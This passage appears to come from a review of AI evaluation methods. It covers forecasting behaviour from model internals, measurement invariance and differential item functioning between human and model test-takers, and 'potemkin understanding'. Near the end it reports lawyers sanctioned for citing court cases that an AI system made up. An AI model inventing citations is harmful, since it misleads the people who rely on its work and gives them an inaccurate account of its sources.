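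The finding about suppression depends on how the heads were sorted. Li and colleagues made their forecasts from heads they identified on familiar strings, but for this finding they sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, where about a quarter of the second kind behave differently. An appendix reports that when they sorted the heads by familiar strings instead, erasing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds. A forecaster could therefore identify the clearest cases of heads that suppress the rule only after seeing the new strings. Heads sorted by the new strings are also a good sign of the nesting rule, since 94% of the models that had one followed it, so a feature can still accompany a behaviour that it suppresses.

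In the models that form questions, disabling the heads changed almost nothing. The heads in these models were a sign that the model followed the rule, but they neither helped nor hindered it.

### Whether a forecast needs the right mechanism

Li and colleagues' experiments show that a forecast can be good without using the mechanism behind the behaviour. Li and colleagues say their aim is prediction, and compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a different response to painkillers without supposing that the hair causes it. Huang and colleagues' results fit the more modest claim that features with the right causal role usually predict better when conditions change.

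The two findings are compatible because they concern different predictions. Li and colleagues compared many models to predict which rule each would follow. A head can help with this if it merely tends to develop in the same models as the rule. Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers were right, so they needed something that varies between answers, which a lasting trait of the model does not. The activity that the model uses to produce each answer is a natural place to look. Borsboom and colleagues made the same distinction for people, separating what explains a difference between two test-takers from what happens inside one of them.

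A sign that plays no part in producing a behaviour can predict it only while the two remain linked. If a developer changed the training so that bracket models developed hierarchical heads but still relied on counting, forecasts based on the heads would fail, just as forecasts based on benchmark scores fail when a developer trains on the benchmark. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 under new settings suggests that the link was weaker in those settings.

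Causal findings from familiar inputs can also fail to carry over to new ones. Erasing the attention patterns in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, but it often changed results on new strings substantially. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

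Neither experiment compares mechanisms with capability scores as evaluators would use them. Huang and colleagues compared mechanisms with confidence and other internal activity, but not with a forecast from past results on similar rewordings. In the bracket experiment, the ordinary score had no predictive value, but an evaluator who thought of "))((" could have learned each model's rule by testing the model on it. Examining a model's mechanisms is most useful when the evaluator can't produce the new conditions or hasn't thought of them.

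The AUROC figures also can't settle whether scores or mechanisms predict better, because the two sets of questions differ. Zhou and colleagues' questions ranged from easy to very hard, which makes success easier to predict, while Huang and colleagues' price questions are nearly all equally demanding. Demand ratings would probably do badly on the price questions, and researchers can't use counterfactual simulation on a new benchmark until someone has proposed a mechanism for it.

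### From brackets to reasoning

The bracket models have between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and the question-forming models have about 19 million. Li and colleagues knew beforehand which rules the models might learn, and could train as many models as they liked. They warn that their results may not hold for real-world models, where the possible rules are unknown and single attention heads matter less.

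Huang and colleagues worked with a real language model, but mostly on tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had already described. They tried the method on one task with Llama 2 13B, where it outperformed the model's confidence (0.877 against at most 0.649). They did not try it with a 70-billion-parameter model because of the cost.

Some newer research uses a mechanism to predict a particular failure instead of an overall success rate. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of a counting task in which Gurnee and others examined a model's attention patterns, worked out what kind of input should mislead it, and constructed one. Lee and colleagues propose something similar for translation. Someone who had never heard of gender bias might notice that a model represents professions and genders in overlapping ways, and write test sentences about women doctors to see if it gets them wrong. An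 ordinary score on those sentences would then test the prediction. Lee and colleagues concede that "overlapping" needs an exact definition first, because different geometric measures predict different failures.

Of these experiments on internals, the one on MMLU came closest to testing a broad capability. Huang and colleagues used the mechanism by which the model picks an option from a list, because they knew of nothing else that questions on algebra and international law had in common. With the misleading fifth option added, this mechanism predicted the model's answers slightly better than confidence did (AUROC 0.810 against 0.770), but on the original questions confidence did better (0.810 against 0.785). The mechanism doesn't explain how the model does algebra.

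## Whether equal scores mean the same in people and in models

MMLU's questions on algebra and international law look much like exam questions for people, and AI developers often test models on real human exams. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, compared the model's results on university and law school entrance tests with the distribution of human scores. Readers naturally assume that a model and a student with equal scores are about equally able. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that this assumption needs its own evidence.

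The assumption holds only if the test works the same way for both groups. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance, and Sühr and colleagues take their definition from William Meredith (1993):

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

Here X is an answer, θ is the test-taker's level of the construct, and G is the group, either people or models. The equation requires people and models at the same level to have the same chance of giving a particular answer. If it holds, then once we know a test-taker's level, learning that it is a model doesn't help us predict its answers.

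Suppose a test of quantitative reasoning has 40 questions, and one asks how many octavo sheets a printer needs for a book of 240 pages. An octavo sheet makes 16 pages, so the answer is 15. The division is easy, but few people know the word "octavo", while language models have learned from plenty of text about old books. Suppose 35% of people at a certain level of reasoning ability answer correctly, but 95% of models at the same level do. The question then violates invariance. One such question hardly affects the total score, but if ten of the 40 had the same gap, a model would on average score six points more than a person who reasons equally well.

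### Finding questions that favour one group

Nobody can observe θ directly, so researchers usually match test-takers by how many of the other questions they got right. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if matched test-takers from two groups have different chances of getting it right. Test makers check for DIF to find questions that are unfair to some group, such as a mathematics problem written in English that is too difficult for some second-language speakers.

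Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied the method to chatbots. They used a chemistry test of 22 questions that 931 high school students had taken, and the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times. For every question, the researchers fitted the equation

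log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

P is the chance of a right answer, R is the number of other questions the test-taker got right, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₃ is zero, β₂ gives the chatbots' advantage over students with the same R. If those students had a 35% chance and the chatbots 95%, as on the octavo question, β₂ would be about 3.6. If β₃ isn't zero, the gap changes with ability and may reverse. The researchers flagged a question if the two terms containing G improved the fit by a meaningful amount and by more than chance would explain.

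Students averaged 71% on the chemistry test and chatbots 76%, but the method flagged ten of the 22 questions. Four favoured the chatbots and six the students. On the entrance exam it flagged ten of the 40. These are some of the chemistry questions, with the share of each group that got them right:

| Question | Students | Chatbots | What two chemistry experts thought it required |
|---|---|---|---|
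| 12 | 56% | 87% | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Tracking a concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Reading an incomplete diagram of particles |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | A long calculation from gas volume to mass |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Seeing what "under the same conditions" implies |

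The gaps are large, but the experts' explanations for them are less well supported. The experts said question 16 favours chatbots because they can follow a quantity through several steps, but they also said question 14 favours students partly because it has several steps. They knew which group each question favoured before they explained it, and they didn't examine any unflagged questions for comparison.

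Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by putting randomly chosen students in the chatbots' place 50 times. The method flagged nothing on the entrance exam but repeatedly flagged three weak chemistry questions, including one of the original ten. For every question that both methods flagged, a second, older method disagreed about which group had the advantage. That looks like a labelling error, because the older method shows chatbots at an advantage on question 6, where they did far worse than students. The 120 chatbot results also contain less information than results from 120 students would, because 20 runs of one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students.

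DIF also can't reveal an advantage that all the questions share equally, because it finds questions that stand out from the rest of the test. If a model had memorised the answers to the whole test, its R would rise along with its score on each question, and the model would look very able.

### Good forecasts without invariance

A test can violate invariance and still predict well within each group. Suppose a firm uses the 40-question test to predict what share of its own sums, none of which involve octavo sheets, a test-taker will get right. Because ten of the test's questions favour models, a model scores 36 where an equally able person scores 30. Both get 80% of the firm's sums right, and in each group an extra point on the test goes with two more percentage points on those sums.

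The firm can forecast the work of both people and models exactly if it uses separate records for each. It goes wrong only if it applies the human rule to a model. It would then expect a model that scores 30 to get 80% of the sums right, when the true figure is 68%. Someone who holds the predictive view can therefore accept that the test isn't invariant and keep separate records.

Sühr and colleagues' version of the one-factor model shows what has gone wrong. It adds a starting level for each test question:

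X_i = α_i + λ_iθ + ε_i

In the firm's case, the loadings λ_i could be the same in both groups while the starting levels α_i are higher for models on ten questions. The same rise in ability would then add as many points to a person's score as to a model's, but equal scores wouldn't mean equal ability. Psychometricians call equality of the loadings alone metric invariance. The starting levels must match too before scores can support a claim that a model reasons as well as the average student.

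### Whether human tests can measure human traits in models

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without validating the test again for models. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead.

They give two reasons why a score might lose its meaning when models take the test. Test makers choose and weight questions using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and those weights may be wrong for models. The construct may also not carry over, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives. Their worked example is a personality questionnaire. *Personality Without Persons?* found that models' answers to this kind of test failed to reproduce the human five-factor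 structure, but such questionnaires don't measure capability.

The word "ontological" is stronger than the argument supports. Sühr and colleagues grant that nobody can prove that language models lack personality, and that researchers can only test whether the statistical model behind a questionnaire fits language models' answers as well as it fits people's. The mistake they identify is drawing a conclusion without the necessary evidence. The robot arm example makes this mistake look worse than it is, because everyone knows that a robot has no pulse, while whether a language model can reason is disputed.

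They also doubt that benchmarks are invariant across models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who improves a model's law score by ten percentage points raises its overall accuracy by about 1.3 points, while the same improvement in chemistry adds only 0.2. This nearly sixfold difference reflects the number of questions in each subject, not the subject's importance to general intelligence.

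They propose developing tests for AI from the start, with constructs that describe how models actually differ. Researchers would have to settle open questions, such as whether a model counts as one test-taker or as a whole population. The answer matters for studies like Zeinfeld and colleagues' that treat repeated runs as separate students. Researchers also need a representative sample of models, which a leaderboard full of closely related entries doesn't provide. But they can do things that psychologists can't, such as giving every model the same extra training on a task before testing it.

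Sühr and colleagues agree with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt that benchmarks are good for ranking models, but add that the rankings stay stable only among models trained on the same data. A model that scores higher than a sample of people on one task may therefore score lower than they do on another.

### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) try to define when a human test is informative about a model. They first observe that people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so an examiner needs only a few questions to catch it.

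"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. People's possible interpretations form a set F_h, and models' form a set F_l. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions on which no mistaken interpretation in F_h gives all the right answers, so a person who passes it must understand the concept. But F_l may contain an interpretation that gives the right answers on the keystone and wrong ones elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

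A human test is valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (F_l equals F_h). Mancoridis and colleagues also write as if human tests were valid *only* under this condition, but that doesn't follow. A model might classify poems as haiku only if they mention a river. No person makes that mistake, but a test that includes a haiku about snow, with no river, would still expose it. To be valid for models, the test only needs to rule out every mistaken interpretation a model might have.

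"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models for potemkins, cases where a model can define a concept correctly but can't use it. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. When asked to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time, with rates from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. They also failed 40% of the tasks that involved editing an example. When classifying examples, they misjudged a little over a quarter (the reported rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

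Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of failures that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't report giving people the same tasks. Many students can recite a definition but not apply it. The researchers concede this for the quadratic formula, and they repeated the analysis with keystones that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. That answers part of the objection, but without a human failure rate, nobody can say how much of the 40% is peculiar to models.

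Mancoridis and colleagues also used an automatic procedure, in which a model that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. Claude, for example, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then disagreed with that answer. Across all models, the grades differed from what they should have been about 31% of the time. They treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, but the true rate could be lower, because an ambiguous question or a slip in counting generations would produce the same disagreement. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never contradicted itself when it judged its own examples of the 32 concepts, yet it did worse than average on this procedure.

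All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Mancoridis and colleagues also accept that, even with potemkins, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But potemkins undermine the inference from a model's exam score to how well it uses the concept elsewhere, which a human's score would normally help predict.

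### Whether the same questions are hard for both

Researchers can also compare people and models across a whole test by checking whether the same questions are hard for both. In *RIDE* (2025), a paper on making mathematics problems harder, difficulty estimated from 35 models' answers had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings of difficulty. Ratings aren't error rates, so some of the mismatch may come from the raters. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used actual human responses in three school subjects and found none of 18 models reliable enough to replace people when test makers try out new questions.

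Agreement between models and people varies considerably from test to test, according to the research reviewed in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026). The same review reports that ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. This alone is not evidence against invariance, because any stronger group finds the questions easier. A difference in *which* questions are hard would be better evidence. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 came closest to the human distribution of answers on another Brazilian exam, although other models outscored it in most subjects.

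Comparisons of factor structure, such as those by Ilić and Gignac and by Beaty and colleagues, also found differences between models and people, but they are harder to interpret. Lin would count a general factor in models' scores as a match with human intelligence tests, but Thomson's overlapping elements would produce that match too. Even a close match in loadings can arise by chance. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 models answered a questionnaire about engagement at work, and agreement between their loadings and people's averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Chance alone gave an average of 0.76, and ten of the models did no better than chance. Capability tests with few factors could also produce close matches by chance.

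Invariance can also fail when only models are tested. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of translated grade-school math problems, 48.3% of the questions showed DIF relative to English, and on MMLU 31.8% did. Across both benchmarks, the average shift in the chance of a right answer was about 22 percentage points. Some of this could be due to poor translations or to the smaller amount of training text in languages like Swahili, which had the highest DIF rate on MMLU. If translating a question can change its difficulty that much, a similar gap between people and models is weak evidence that they have different constructs.

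### When a different method matters

People also solve the same problem in different ways. To add 98 and 47, one child works column by column, and another adds 100 to 47 and subtracts 2. Their teacher gives both the same mark and treats it as a measure of arithmetic in each case. If a different method always meant that a test was measuring a different ability, no test could compare these two children. The way a model adds is therefore not enough reason by itself to reject its score.

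Invariance suggests that a difference in method matters when it changes the chance of success on some questions among test-takers of equal ability. If models A and B both score 90%, but A always fails sums where carries run through three columns, a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis would probably flag those sums as favouring B. The second child's shortcut might likewise give an advantage on 98 + 47 but not on 364 + 278.

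The construct may be the same even when invariance fails. Sühr and colleagues hold that such a failure means either that the test is flawed or that the construct differs between the groups. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 questions from American school tests and found another explanation for many cases. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test makers had included on purpose. Two groups of students can be equally good at mathematics overall while one is better at geometry. Similarly, reading diagrams is part of chemistry, so a chatbot that fails diagram questions may have uneven knowledge of chemistry, and the test may still measure the same construct. Invariance can also hold between systems that work quite differently. For example, it holds on three-digit sums if a careful clerk and a pocket calculator both get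 every one right.

As with claims about a single model, the method matters if a comparison is about how the answers are produced, but not if it is about results on the task. Comparisons are harder when people use a human test to infer something it doesn't test. A person who passes the bar exam has usually also learned not to invent court cases, so clients can reasonably expect both legal knowledge and real citations. Sühr and colleagues warn that a model's pass encourages the same trust, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. They don't show that exam results had misled those lawyers, but passing the exam clearly doesn't show that a model's citations are real. A law firm could get that assurance by checking the citations in a sample of the model's work, without learning how the model writes them.

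A difference in method can be useful if it leads to different mistakes. Suppose a clerk and a model each get 10% of a firm's invoices wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of invoices, so comparing their answers will expose most of the clerk's mistakes. The comparison would expose none of them if the model made the same mistakes.
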